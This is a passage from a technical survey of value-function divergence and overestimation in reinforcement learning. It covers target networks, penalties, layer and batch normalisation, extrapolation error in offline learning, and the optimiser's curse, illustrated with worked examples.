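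Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, combine the two remedies and prove convergence for several linear algorithms that can otherwise diverge. Their theorems require the copy to change much more slowly than the main weights, both step sizes to shrink on a suitable schedule, and the features to be small relative to the penalty. The algorithm also cuts weights back to a fixed maximum length at two points, though with a large maximum this rarely happens. The weights then converge to the solution of (A + λI)w = b, where the plain TD solution would satisfy Aw = b. (In this formula λ multiplies an average over the data, so its scale differs from that of the sum above.)

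A large enough penalty is sufficient for evaluating a fixed policy, even without a target network. In Q-learning, the action that maximises the target can change whenever the weights change, and it is not clear that any penalty controls this. If the target uses a frozen copy of the weights, the main weights are fitted by ordinary regression whichever action the maximum selects. Zhang and colleagues could therefore cover Q-learning even when the behaviour policy changes with the estimates and differs greatly from the greedy policy.

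On Baird's star, Zhang and colleagues' algorithms converged even with no penalty, while the standard ones diverged despite a mild penalty. Zhang and colleagues left open the question of when the penalty can be zero. It cannot always be zero, because in the two-state example with γ = 0.99, even an arbitrarily slow target network diverges without a penalty.

### When a penalty makes the answer worse

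In ordinary regression, a ridge penalty shrinks the weights toward zero, which usually reduces accuracy only modestly. With bootstrapping, it can do much more damage. In the two-state example with rewards of −3.9 for leaving state 1 and 1 for every step in state 2, γ = 0.9 and equal sampling, the features fit the true values almost perfectly, but TD diverges unless the penalty coefficient λ exceeds 0.4. Above that threshold, it converges to w = −1.9/(λ − 0.4).

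| Penalty λ | Estimate for state 1 (true value 5.1) | Estimate for state 2 (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | diverges | diverges |
| 0.5 | −19 | −38 |
| 1 | −3.2 | −6.3 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

Every finite penalty large enough to stabilise the updates gives both value estimates the wrong sign. No penalty gives better estimates than an infinite one, which sets both to zero.

Manek and Kolter (2022), in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, call a learned value function vacuous if no penalty makes it better than guessing zero everywhere. They construct a three-state process whose features represent the true values to within about 0.0001, yet under one sampling distribution the solution is vacuous, with or without a penalty. Zhang and colleagues had proved an upper limit on the error of the penalised solution, but Manek and Kolter calculate that in this example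 the limit is about 2,000 times the size of the true values. Guessing zero has an error equal to the size of the true values, so the limit gives almost no information about the solution's accuracy.

A small penalty can also spoil an accurate solution. With 90% of the updates on the third state, the error in the same process becomes arbitrarily large as λ approaches 0.0634. With this weighting, the matrix A has eigenvalues 0.118 and −0.063. The penalty adds λ to both, so the negative one reaches zero near λ = 0.0634, where A + λI has no inverse. However, the negative eigenvalue also means that step-by-step TD would diverge without the penalty. Only methods that solve for the fixed point directly, such as least-squares TD, which estimates A and b from the data, can find the accurate solution without the penalty. For ordinary TD, this example shows the penalty failing to fix a problem more than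 causing one.

Manek and Kolter give two further cases. In the first, an algorithm that learns emphatic weights with a penalty reweights its data incorrectly, and at certain penalties near 0.0002 its value estimates are very far off. Penalising the value function as well does not correct them. In the second, they trained a hundred neural networks with plain TD on a nine-state process, and the error rose at a penalty of around 0.001 before it fell. These networks had only three hidden units, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is in large ones.

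They recommend testing penalties over several orders of magnitude. This is sensible, but it requires a way to measure how accurate the values are, and the training loss is a poor measure. The best penalty also changes with the sampling distribution. In one of their examples, the best penalty for one distribution gave vacuous or nearly vacuous values under two others. An online agent could easily have this problem, because its data change throughout training.

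### Layer normalisation

Normalisation is a more targeted response to self-excitation than a penalty on all the weights, because it acts on how the network generalises from one input to another.

A ReLU unit with a positive input u · x outputs u · x, so doubling x doubles the output. The last layer contributes φ(x) · φ(x′) to the kernel, the dot product of the features at the two inputs. If x′ is far from the origin in a similar direction to x, its features are large. The product can then exceed φ(x) · φ(x), the effect of the update at x itself, and this imbalance drives self-excitation.

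Layer normalisation rescales the signals in a layer separately for each input. For a layer with values h₁, …, hₙ, it computes

LN(h)ᵢ = (hᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the n values and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) uses exactly this form, while many implementations add a learned scale and shift. The values (1, 2, 3) become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and so do (10, 20, 30). Moving an input further out in the same direction therefore eventually stops changing the features. The normalised vector also has a length of at most √n, or 16 for 256 units, so the last layer cannot receive arbitrarily large inputs.

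If all feature vectors have the same length, φ(x′) · φ(x) is never more than φ(x) · φ(x). A single transition then cannot cause self-reinforcing growth in the value estimates through the last layer, but several transitions together can. Suppose states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3, and all three feature vectors have length 1, with those of states 1 and 2 lying 45 degrees to either side of state 3's. If the weight vector points along the features of state 3 with length w, the estimates are 0.71w for states 1 and 2 and w for state 3. At γ = 0.99 the target for states 1 and 2 is 0.99w, so updates there increase w. If the data include no transitions from state 3, no update corrects this increase.

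In 2023, Yue and colleagues compared normalisation with other remedies on offline data from a simulated walking robot, without a delayed target network. They measured divergence by the largest eigenvalue of the feedback matrix. Layer normalisation kept this eigenvalue low and the estimates stable. Weight normalisation, which separates the length of each weight vector from its direction, also clearly reduced the eigenvalue. Weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, had little effect. Penalising the actor for departing from logged actions also worked, but it biased the learned policy.

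### Mazes and missing transitions

That bias hurts performance on AntMaze, a set of tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. The logged trajectories are mostly poor, so copying them is not enough. Yue and colleagues started from Diffusion-QL, whose actor generates actions with a diffusion model and is penalised for deviating from the logged data.

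On one large maze, a weak penalty of 0.5 produced decent scores at first, but then the values diverged and the scores fell to zero. A strong penalty of 10 kept the values from diverging, but the robot never escaped the maze. With layer normalisation in the critic, the weak penalty was enough to keep the values stable and the scores good throughout.

Across six mazes, layer normalisation raised the average score over the last ten checkpoints from 29.6 to 80.8. The best of the other methods compared reached 77.2. Scores at each run's best checkpoint differ much less, at 75.4 without normalisation and 87.4 with it. The original algorithm had therefore learned to solve many of the mazes but lost the ability later in training, and most of the gain from normalisation came from preventing this loss.

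Yue and colleagues found that every existing method diverged with only 1% of the transitions, and these methods scored between about 50 and 150 points in total over nine locomotion tasks. Layer normalisation raised the total for conservative Q-learning from 50 to 300 and for TD3+BC, an actor-critic method with an imitation penalty, from 70 to 228. With the full datasets, it changed the scores only slightly.

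A total of 300 is only 33 points per task, while the best methods averaged over 90 with all the data. Normalisation stopped the critic from undermining learning from the 1% of the data that remained, but it couldn't make up for the missing data.

### Training without a target network

A target network may be unnecessary if normalisation weakens the feedback enough. Yue and colleagues tested this in online training with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that gives its actor a bonus for staying random. On two tasks, SAC with layer normalisation and no target network did as well as ordinary SAC. With neither, SAC's scores stayed near zero.

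Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, supply a theorem. Pick any direction in which the weights might move, and let g(x) be the rate at which the estimate at x changes as they do. Their condition for stability is that

γ × average of g(x′)g(x) − average of g(x)² + average of δc(x)

is negative for every direction, where δ is the TD error and c(x) is the rate at which g(x) itself changes. The first two terms are the familiar contest between the target and the prediction, which off-policy data can tip the wrong way. The last term is zero for linear functions and accounts for divergence like that on the spiral, where the data were on-policy.

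Layer normalisation combined with a ridge penalty can satisfy the condition, and TD then converges without a target network or a replay buffer. The proof also assumes that the step sizes shrink and the weights stay in a bounded region. The theorem needs the penalty as well as normalisation, so Manek and Kolter's warnings about penalties still apply.

PQN is Q-learning with a normalised network. It trained up to 50 times faster than DQN in elapsed time, competed with much more complicated methods on Atari, and converged on Baird's star where unnormalised versions failed. But PQN also changes the other parts of the triad. It replaces the large replay buffer with fresh data from many parallel copies of the environment, so the data are closer to on-policy. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) explains that PQN also replaces one-step targets with λ-returns, which are weighted averages of n-step returns and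 bootstrap less. Its success on Atari is therefore good evidence for the whole combination, but weaker evidence that layer normalisation alone can replace a target network.

### Many updates per step

An easy way to learn more from each transition is to make more gradient updates per environment step. However, if a critic's errors reinforce themselves, extra updates give it more opportunity to diverge before new data arrive. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They trained a SAC agent on 1,000 random transitions for up to 100,000 updates before letting it continue normally.

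The estimates started at reasonable levels and then diverged. Agents with more of this early training generally took longer to start learning afterwards, but most eventually learned. The estimates were far off even on transitions the critic had already seen. This counts against the explanation in earlier work that such failures come from overfitting to early experience, because an overfitted critic should be accurate on those transitions. Hussing and colleagues found similar divergence in normal training with 32 updates per step, and it could begin at any point in a run.

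The usual remedies were not enough. The agent already used the lower of two critics' estimates, a standard correction for maximisation bias. Keeping the actor close to the logged actions reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it. Weight decay and dropout helped somewhat and needed tuning for each task. What worked was to divide the critic's last hidden features by their length:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) / ‖φ(s, a)‖

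No estimate can then exceed the length of w, so the earlier layers cannot inflate the values. The divergence in the extreme test disappeared. On a 15-task benchmark, the normalised agent performed as well with 8 updates per step as an unnormalised agent with 32 updates per step and periodic network resets. Normalisation strongly restrains divergence but does not rule it out, because the length of w itself has no limit.

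### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation uses a similar formula to layer normalisation, but computes the mean and variance of each unit over a batch of inputs rather than over the units for one input. The output for one transition therefore depends on the other transitions in the batch. At test time, programs usually replace the batch's statistics with a running average from earlier batches.

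Batch normalisation causes trouble for a critic because the current state-action pairs contain logged actions, while the targets need the critic's values at the actor's actions. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, batch normalisation kept the feedback low at first, but it rose later and the estimates oscillated. CrossQ (2024), which *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) builds on, passes both kinds of pairs through the critic in a joint batch so that they share normalisation statistics. CrossQ needs no target network and learns from considerably fewer samples than SAC.

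Batch normalisation kept failing on Atari. A mismatch between input actions can't be the cause there, because the network receives only the screen and outputs a value for every action. Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, traced the failures to the running averages, which go out of date as the network and the data change. In their tests of C51, a DQN variant that predicts a distribution of returns, on 26 games, the score averaged over training was 48% of the unnormalised network's when targets were computed with running averages, and 154% when they were computed with statistics from the current batch. The latter score was also higher than with layer normalisation.

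The advantage grew with the number of updates. C51 improved up to 2 updates per step and got worse beyond 4, both without normalisation and with layer normalisation. The best version, which combined batch normalisation with weight vectors of fixed length, scored about 11.5 times the unnormalised baseline at 8 updates per step and held that level at 12. Normalisation does not account for all of this gain, because the baseline made only one update every four steps and the best version also used a decaying learning rate. C51 averages over a fixed range of possible returns, so its estimates cannot grow without bound, and the gain must come from better learning within that range.

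Palenicek and colleagues found the same sensitivity in PQN. On the game Pong, the agent played at random with running averages, but scored about 20 out of a possible 21 with batch statistics for both acting and targets. After 400 million frames on 26 games, batch normalisation had a slightly higher aggregate score than layer normalisation, 4.59 compared with 4.14. With a different training loss, both scored about 4.67.

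Whether batch normalisation should use current-batch statistics or running averages depends on the setting. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that, when the critic guides the actor's update, running averages led to stable learning, while current-batch statistics made the policy much worse. However, running averages did poorly on a four-legged robot when the replay buffer was small. Layer normalisation does not require this choice, which is a practical reason to use it even where batch normalisation can score higher.

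### Normalising the values themselves

The methods so far rescale signals inside the network. Lee and colleagues instead rescale the critic's output in the training loss. Their aim is to stop the runaway team values that a nonlinear mixing network produced. They compute the mean μ and the average absolute deviation σ of the estimates in each batch, treat both as constants, and apply (Q − μ)/σ to the prediction and the target alike. The mean cancels, and the loss becomes

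(Q − y)² / σ²

where y is the target. Dividing by a constant does not move the minimum, so the Bellman solution stays the same.

The division shrinks the updates as the values spread out. In the original two-state example with equal sampling, σ is half the size of w, so the average change in w becomes proportional to 1/w instead of w. This slows the divergence but doesn't stop it, because the weight still grows with the square root of the number of updates. At γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, it would climb from 1 to about 600 in a million updates, whereas ordinary TD would overflow long before that.

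In Lee and colleagues' test, with two agents controlling a simulated robot, the values stayed bounded and the team performed about as well as its expert data. When only the actor's objective was rescaled, the values kept growing slowly. The theory does not fully explain why the complete method worked so well, because dividing the loss by σ² cannot change the sign of the feedback.

Rescaling the actor's objective can still help for other reasons. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming (2026)* trained three kinds of actor on identical critics in ten environments. Each actor balances high values against staying close to the data, and this balance depends on the scale of the values. Without rescaling, the best average score was 24.5. Dividing by the average size of Q raised it to 29.5, and dividing by the average size of the advantage, which is an action's value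 minus the value of the state, raised it to 49.3. If two actions are worth 100 and 101, dividing by about 100 nearly erases the difference, but dividing by the average size of the advantage preserves it.

### What current methods use

Recent off-policy methods combine several stabilisers. *FlashSAC* (2026), a method for robots with many joints, starts from a plain critic and adds shortcut connections between layers, batch normalisation, further feature normalisation, prediction of a distribution of scaled returns, and weight normalisation. With these additions, the weights, features and gradients stayed bounded in size throughout training, and performance improved. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) combines a distributional critic with the lower of two critics' estimates.

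Target networks are no longer universal, but they have not disappeared. According to Palenicek and colleagues, some successors of CrossQ keep its batch normalisation and bring the delayed copy back. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) keeps its target network but also tried a preliminary variant with batch normalisation in its place. These papers also tested what happens without individual parts:

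| Change | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the distributional critic or the second critic from *D2 Actor Critic* | three locomotion tasks | clearly worse; worst without both |
| Remove weight normalisation from *FlashSAC* | robot control | modest loss, but less robust when data are scarce |
| Replace the target network with batch normalisation in the actor-free method | one walking task | faster early learning, similar final score |

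Such tests make the stabilisers hard to rank. *FlashSAC* added its components one after another, so the gain from adding a component equals the loss from removing it from the full method only for the last one, weight normalisation. An earlier component might be redundant once the later ones are present. Most of these experiments also measure performance rather than divergence, and a distributional critic can improve learning even on tasks where the values would not have diverged without it.

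The benefit of normalisation also depends on which network is normalised. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) added layer normalisation to the actor of a method whose critic was already stable, and performance on 14 control tasks fell. That makes sense if the feedback arises in the critic, which, unlike the actor, is trained on targets computed from its own outputs.

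## Errors at actions missing from the data

A dataset for offline learning usually contains only a few of the actions possible in each state. The critic still assigns a value to every action, and its training targets depend on those values. Normalisation and target networks can help keep the values finite, but they cannot provide the outcomes of actions missing from the data.

### A familiar state and an unfamiliar action

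Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates at unseen state-action pairs. The error enters through the training target

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the data, but the next action π(s′) comes from the policy being trained. If the data doesn't include that action in s′ or a similar state, its estimated value is a guess. The update then moves Q(s, a) toward a target that includes this guess, even though the pair (s, a) is in the data.

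"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" attributes extrapolation error to three related causes: absent data, model bias and training mismatch. Absent data means that the dataset has too few examples near (s′, π(s′)) to constrain the value estimate there, so the estimate can be arbitrarily bad.

Model bias also affects actions that are in the data if their outcomes are random. If an action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and the log contains three attempts, there is a one in eight chance that all three give 1. A critic that fits the log perfectly then estimates the action's value as 1 instead of 0.5. Xi, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable performance analysis towards offline reinforcement learning*, derive an upper limit on this error for finite problems. If every state appears N times and the behaviour policy takes action a with probability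 π_b(a|s), each step adds a term proportional to 1/√(N π_b(a|s)). An action taken one time in a hundred adds ten times as much as an action taken every time, and the limit is infinite for an action the policy never takes.

Training mismatch arises because the loss weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the data. Suppose a crude critic has to give two actions the same value, the first action has reward 0 and the second has reward 1, and the first makes up 99% of the data. The best fit is 0.01 for both, which is far too low for a policy that always takes the second action. Reweighting the loss to match that policy would fix this example, but it would not help if the data lacked the second action altogether, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) also points out.

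### How the error passes between states

When a problem is small enough to store its values in a table, the error has an exact formula. Let p(s′|s, a) be the true transition probabilities and p_B(s′|s, a) the transition frequencies in the dataset. A state-action pair missing from the dataset keeps its initial value in the table, so Fujimoto and colleagues treat it as a move that ends the episode with that value as the reward.

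Let Q be the true value of a policy π, Q_B the value learned from the dataset, and ε = Q − Q_B, so that overestimation makes ε negative. Writing out the Bellman equation for Q and for Q_B, subtracting, and replacing Q(s′, a′) with Q_B(s′, a′) + ε(s′, a′) gives

ε(s, a) = Σ [p(s′|s, a) − p_B(s′|s, a)] [r + γV_B(s′)] + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) Σ π(a′|s′) ε(s′, a′)

where V_B(s′) is the average of Q_B(s′, a′) over the policy's actions. The part before the plus sign between the sums is the error created at (s, a) by wrong transition frequencies. The rest is the discounted error of the pairs that follow. The formula has the same form as the Bellman equation, with newly created error in place of reward, so errors add up along a trajectory as rewards do.

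The three-cell column shows this with γ = 0.9. Suppose the log contains one walk straight down from s₁ to the exit, and the table entry for moving up from s₂ starts at 2 while all the others start at 0. Q-learning sets Q(s₃, down) to 1 and Q(s₂, down) to 0.9, both correct. But the highest entry at s₂ is still the initial 2, so Q(s₁, down) becomes 1.8. The resulting policy moves back and forth between s₁ and s₂ forever, so its true return is 0. The error is −2 at the missing pair and −1.8 at (s₁, down), even though the log records the move down from s₁ accurately. If the missing entry had started at 0, the agent would have walked straight to the reward.

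Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the error is zero for every possible reward function exactly when p_B equals p at every state-action pair the policy visits. In a deterministic environment, one recorded transition per pair is enough. A dataset can therefore be used to evaluate exactly any policy that takes only the recorded actions. Their batch-constrained Q-learning is based on this idea.

### Three experiments with a hopping robot

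Fujimoto and colleagues also measured the problem in neural networks, using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In three experiments, they trained an agent with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, using only data from another DDPG agent.

In the "final buffer" experiment, the agent that collected the data trained for a million steps with heavy random noise on its actions, and the learner received all the resulting data. This setup was meant to give wide coverage, but the learner's value estimates were still highly unstable, and it performed much worse than that agent.

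In the "imitation" experiment, the data were a million transitions from a trained expert. The learner soon preferred actions the expert had not taken, because it overrated them. Its value estimates diverged rapidly and it failed to learn the task. Expert data cover a narrow range of actions, so they contain almost no evidence about how badly other actions turn out.

The "concurrent" experiment is the most informative. Two agents trained side by side for a million steps with the same algorithm and replay buffer, but only one acted and filled the buffer. The acting agent learned well and its value estimates stayed stable. The other did much worse in every trial, and its estimates diverged. The data were evidently good enough to learn from, since the acting agent had done so. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the difference between the agents' initial policies was enough to cause the failure.

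### One state and one recorded action

An example with a one-weight critic shows why these errors tend to be overestimates. Suppose one state always leads back to itself, every reward is 0, and actions are numbers from 0 to 1. The critic is Q(a) = wa, so w = 0 is correct. The data contain only the action a = 0.5.

If w is positive, the highest-rated action is a = 1, with an estimate of w. The target is γw and the current estimate at the recorded action is 0.5w. The TD error is therefore (γ − 0.5)w, and since the gradient is 0.5, the update is

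w ← [1 + 0.5η(γ − 0.5)] w

For any γ above 0.5, w grows. If w is negative, the highest-rated action is a = 0, with an estimate of 0. The target is then 0, the TD error is −0.5w, and the update is

w ← (1 − 0.25η) w

which returns w to 0. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, a hundred updates turn a weight of 1 into about 11.3 and a weight of −1 into about −0.08. If both starting weights are equally likely, the average weight is 0 before training and 5.6 afterwards. The maximum amplifies positive errors and repairs negative ones, so errors that are unbiased at the start become overestimates.

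The growth sustains itself because each update at a = 0.5 raises the estimate at a = 1, which sets the target, by twice as much. A positive w grows whenever γ is greater than the recorded action, so at γ = 0.99 it would grow even with data at a = 0.95. If the target used the recorded action instead of the maximum, w would slowly shrink toward 0, whether it was positive or negative.

Double Q-learning offers little protection here, because two critics of this form with positive weights would both have their maximum at a = 1 and overestimate its value. In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) found that Double DQN overestimated severely on offline Atari data, and more so with smaller datasets. Overestimation fell drastically when the target used the next action in the log, which suggests that most of the overestimation came from extrapolation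 rather than ordinary maximisation bias.

Gulcehre and colleagues also prove that Q-learning can diverge when the data include every transition on the best path. In their example, the best action in the starting state ends the episode with a reward of 1. Another action leads to a second state, and from there a recorded move leads to a third, where the log stops. A small network gives these two states the values w and βw, whatever the action. If β is above 1/γ and w starts out positive, w grows without bound. The wrong action in the starting state has a target of γw, so its estimate eventually passes 1 and the agent gives up the reward. (With a negative starting weight, w would fall without bound, but the agent would still choose correctly.)

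### How small errors add up

Overestimates can become large without diverging. Suppose that at every backup the chosen next action is overrated by b, on top of any error already in the critic. If e is the error at the recorded pairs, each backup changes it to

e ← γ(e + b)

Starting from 0, the error is γb after one backup and γb + γ²b after two. It approaches

γb + γ²b + γ³b + … = γb/(1 − γ)

A bias of b at every backup eventually adds up to an error of 9b at γ = 0.9 and 99b at γ = 0.99. In the second case, the error is already about 63b after a hundred backups. The maximum of the ten noisy estimates in the first section had a bias of 1.54, which would add up to about 152 if it were repeated at every backup. A bias of 0.05 would add up to about 5, which a check for impossible values would usually miss.

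In the one-state example, b grows with e rather than staying constant. The highest-rated action's estimate exceeds the recorded one's by 0.5w, which is as large as the error at the recorded action. More generally, if b is always a fraction k of e, each backup multiplies the error by γ(1 + k). At γ = 0.99, the error grows with each backup if k exceeds about 1%.

More training makes these errors worse if the dataset never changes. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) derive a similar recursion in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and also conclude that errors accumulate through TD updates because no new state-action pairs or rewards arrive to correct them.

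### Why acting corrects overestimates

An agent that can act will try the action it overrates. In the column, suppose the agent with the faulty entry of 2 can move and keeps learning with a step size of 1. Its first move up from s₂ lowers that entry to 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, and the move back down lowers Q(s₁, down) to 1.46. After four moves up, the entry for going up has fallen to 0.86, below the 0.9 for going down, so the agent walks to the exit. The entry is still above its true value of 0.73, but the error no longer affects the agent's choice.

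The agent avoids actions whose values it underestimates, so correcting these errors requires deliberate exploration. Overestimates can be useful in online learning because they lead the agent to parts of the environment where it has little data.

Visiting a missing action once does not always correct its estimate. In the one-state example, an agent with a positive w would take a = 1, and each update there would lower w in proportion to (1 − γ)w. Updates on old data at a = 0.5 would still raise w. At γ = 0.9, w falls only if more than two thirds of the updates come from the new action, and at γ = 0.99 the share has to exceed 96%. A large replay buffer filled mostly with old data can therefore delay the correction. Most networks are more flexible than a single weight and can lower one estimate without lowering the others as much.

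### Active and passive learners on Atari

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the concurrent experiment to 57 Atari games. They borrowed the design from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only the one that controlled the movement developed adequate vision. In the Atari version, two Double DQN agents started from different random weights and trained on the same batches in the same order, but only one, the active agent, played the game to collect data.

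The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent preferred, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, they ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network also strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training.

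Ostrovski and colleagues tested the role of bootstrapping on four of the games by giving the passive agent the active agent's training targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but it still played much worse in all but the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it.

In a stricter test, both agents started from the same trained network. The active agent stopped learning and only generated data, while the passive agent continued to train on that data. The passive agent's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, even though the data came from its own starting policy. Performance collapsed more slowly when the agent trained on a frozen replay buffer containing data from several earlier policies.

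The collapse also occurred without Q-learning's maximum and even without bootstrapping. When the passive network was trained by regression on observed returns, it predicted the returns in its data accurately but misjudged actions that were rare there, so choosing the highest-rated action produced bad play. The column's faulty entry of 2 would cause the same failure however well the rest of the table fitted the log. This failure differs from the deadly triad, which needs bootstrapping.

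Several other changes identify which data help:

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| More random actions by the active agent | performance closer to the active agent's |
| Randomness in the environment instead | no substantial change |
| A larger replay buffer | slower decline, but still a substantial gap |
| More updates on the same data | worse performance |
| 10–20% of its own data in each batch | much smaller gap |
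| 50% of its own data | no gap |

Random actions add evidence about alternatives, but randomness in the environment adds no new choices because it only repeats the agent's previous action. Gulcehre and colleagues saw a similar effect on a navigation task, where replacing a quarter of an expert's actions with random ones improved the offline reinforcement learning methods or left them unaffected, but made direct imitation considerably worse.

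The results with the agent's own data are the best evidence that interaction corrects errors. The passive agent needed to control only enough of its data to test its own mistakes. Ostrovski and colleagues also conjecture that deep reinforcement learning without strong regularisation is unstable on almost any fixed dataset. Without that limit, the conjecture would be too broad as a prediction about current methods, since their agents had neither normalised critics nor any penalty on unseen actions. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) applies the same design to agents that learn a model of their environment. In that setting, an active agent can also use its own experience to correct the model.

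### Extrapolation error during online learning

An online agent, like an offline one, can overestimate the value of actions missing from its data, because interaction corrects an overestimate only after the agent has taken the action. *MAD-TD* (2024) explains that the replay buffer supplies the next state, but the current policy may choose an action there that no earlier policy took.

*For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports extrapolation error in training a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The critic received each raw state-action pair along with a learned description of it. The robot's action has 8 numbers, while the description has 256. Scores rose overall across ten runs, but with large dips that coincided with jumps in the estimated values.

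Changing the size of the action-dependent inputs, while keeping the state description fixed, affected how stable the estimates were. The proposed explanation is that larger action-dependent inputs make an unfamiliar action look much more different from familiar ones, so the network extrapolates further. The size of the replay buffer also affected how severe the instability was.

To fix this, they limited the next-state estimate in each target to the range of estimates at pairs in the data. In the one-state example, the only such estimate is 0.5w, so the target becomes 0.5γw. This is smaller in magnitude than the current estimate, so w shrinks instead of growing. Limiting the targets stabilised the estimates on Ant. It does not give the true value of an unfamiliar action, but an online agent only needs its estimates to stay reasonable until it tries the action.

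### Missing actions or bad generalisation?

Researchers explain these errors in two ways. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that many attribute the failures to uncertainty about unseen actions, where neural networks tend to be overconfident. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) attributes them to value functions generalising too far from the recorded actions. The first explanation implies a need for more data or fewer unfamiliar actions, while the second suggests that a different network could do better with the same data.

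Missing data clearly matter, since the passive Atari agents did better when the data included more random actions, and better still when it included data they had collected themselves. In another test, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network to copy the active network's values for every action in each state, including actions the active agent had not taken. This greatly reduced the gap between the two agents and closed it in some games. In the Hopper imitation task, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup found that allowing a policy to move further from the expert's actions lowered its score and made its values less stable.

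But a missing action need not have a high value. In the column, an initial entry of 0 did no harm. With a neural network or other function approximator, a missing action's value depends on how the method generalises, which can mislead an agent even when every recorded pair has the right value. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup give an example with two states and two actions. Action a₁ gives a reward of 1 in state s₀ and leads to s₁, where a₀ gives no reward and leads back to s₀. The log contains only these two moves, which are the best ones. A method that averages over similar transitions with the same action values them correctly, at 5.26 and 4.74 for γ = 0.9. But it has only one example of each action, so it gives a₁ the value 5.26 in both states. An agent that picks the highest-valued action therefore chooses a₁ in s₁, where it gives no reward.

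Results from neural networks support the same conclusion. Ostrovski and colleagues found that, on small control tasks, the gap between active and passive agents shrank with wider networks and grew with deeper ones. On Atari, the passive agent did as well as the active one when it used the active agent's layers for all but the last, linear layer and trained only that one. The Atari result is indirect evidence, because the shared layers also carried over what the active agent had learned. Yue and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since adding layer normalisation to the network stopped the divergence on the same data.

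*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) distinguishes unseen actions between recorded ones from those beyond them. Data on several sides constrain the estimates between recorded actions, but a rising trend can continue unchecked beyond them, as in Q(a) = wa. The recorded actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum possible size, while the actions with the highest estimates were almost always at the boundary of the allowed range. This was true even with layer normalisation, so keeping the values finite does not ensure that the agent picks a sensible action.

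Generalisation therefore explains more than missing data does about which missing actions get high values and how large the errors become. Missing data explain why the errors persist. If the recorded transitions are compatible with both a good and a bad outcome for an untried action, no network can learn from a fixed log which outcome would have occurred. Forbidding all unseen actions would avoid the problem, but *Quantile Q-Learning* notes that it would also give up useful generalisation.

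A weak offline policy can have causes other than a bad value function. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that current methods were often limited by how well they turned the value function into a policy, and by how well that policy handled new states. Those methods, unlike the DDPG and Double DQN agents in the experiments above, already had protections against extrapolation error.

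## How policies move toward the value function's errors

A critic's errors may average out to zero over all actions, but over the actions a policy chooses, the average error is usually positive, because the policy picks actions with high estimates and overrated actions are more likely to have them. This happens even when the critic's values never diverge.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect in decision analysis, where people rank projects by estimated value. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, so on average it is at least the best option's true value. The chosen option's true value cannot exceed the best option's. Its estimate is therefore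 at least as high as its true value on average, and higher whenever noise can change the choice.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example. Three options each have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment from choosing that option is 0.85.

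Maximisation bias is generally only part of the disappointment. The bias is the gap between the highest estimate and the highest true value. The disappointment also includes the loss from choosing the wrong action. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, with the same errors as before. The highest estimate averages 1.20, a bias of 0.20. But the worse action has the higher estimate 24% of the time, so the chosen action is worth only 0.76 on average, and the disappointment is 0.44. It would be 0.56 if the two actions were equally good and 0.06 if their values were 3 apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) found the same decline as the values moved further apart when they corrected an error in their original simulation.

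A Bayesian remedy shrinks each estimate toward its prior mean, and shrinks noisier estimates more. Suppose action values have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 0.75, while an estimate of 1.0 with an error variance of 0.1 shrinks only to 0.91, so the second action now ranks first. If the prior and the error variances are right, the chosen action's true value matches its shrunken estimate on average. An ordinary critic provides neither a prior nor error variances. It outputs one number per action, with no indication of how many transitions support it.

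### Climbing the critic's surface

With continuous actions, the actor does this selecting by moving its action uphill on the critic's surface, a small step at a time:

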